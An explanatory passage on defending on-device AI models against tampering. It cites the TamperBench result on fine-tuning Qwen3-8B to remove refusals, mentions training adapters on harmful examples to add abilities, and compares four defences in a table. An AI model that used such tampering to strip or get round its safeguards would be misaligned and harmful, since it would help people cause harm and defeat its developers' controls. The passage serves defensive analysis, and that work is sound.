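TamperBench offers some evidence that a model's ability to help with harmful requests matters separately from its willingness. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with Qwen3-8B solely to make it comply, its exam score fell from 59 to 18 percent. It answered harmful requests but probably wasn't much help with them. A more careful attack, however, kept most of the model's ability. An attacker would presumably also be able to keep whatever ability a small or specialised model had to begin with.

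A determined owner can add abilities as well as remove refusals. Apple gives developers a toolkit for training *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that teach its model new skills. Someone with enough harmful examples could train a similar adapter for a copied model. But the model would still have only 3 billion parameters, so a larger open-weight model would be a more sensible starting point.

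This approach makes the assistant less useful. Many people want a phone assistant that can discuss anything, and they may install an unguarded one if the vendor's version can only edit their emails.

### The four measures compared

| Measure | Attacker it stops | Privacy | Offline use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | An owner without expert material to retrain the model or put in the prompt | Unaffected | Yes | Pretraining a model; some legitimate knowledge lost |
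| Training against tampering | Someone who fine-tunes briefly or by accident | Unaffected | Yes | Extra training; sometimes a much weaker model |
| Keeping abilities on a server | An owner who wants to copy the weights or remove the guard | Prompts leave the device, though a design like Apple's can hide who sent them | No | Running the servers |
| Limiting the model | Outside attackers, through the app's restrictions; an owner gains little from a bypass | Unaffected | Yes | Fewer features |

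A developer can combine these defences. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a filtered model on its own servers could keep risky reference material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, since the model can use facts in its prompt. A company that wants to share its laboratory records through a model on its customers' phones could similarly keep the records on a server and send each customer only the passages they may see. Customers would need a connection to fetch new passages, and could keep any they had received. The server would then decide who may read which document, and an access matrix can state that rule exactly.
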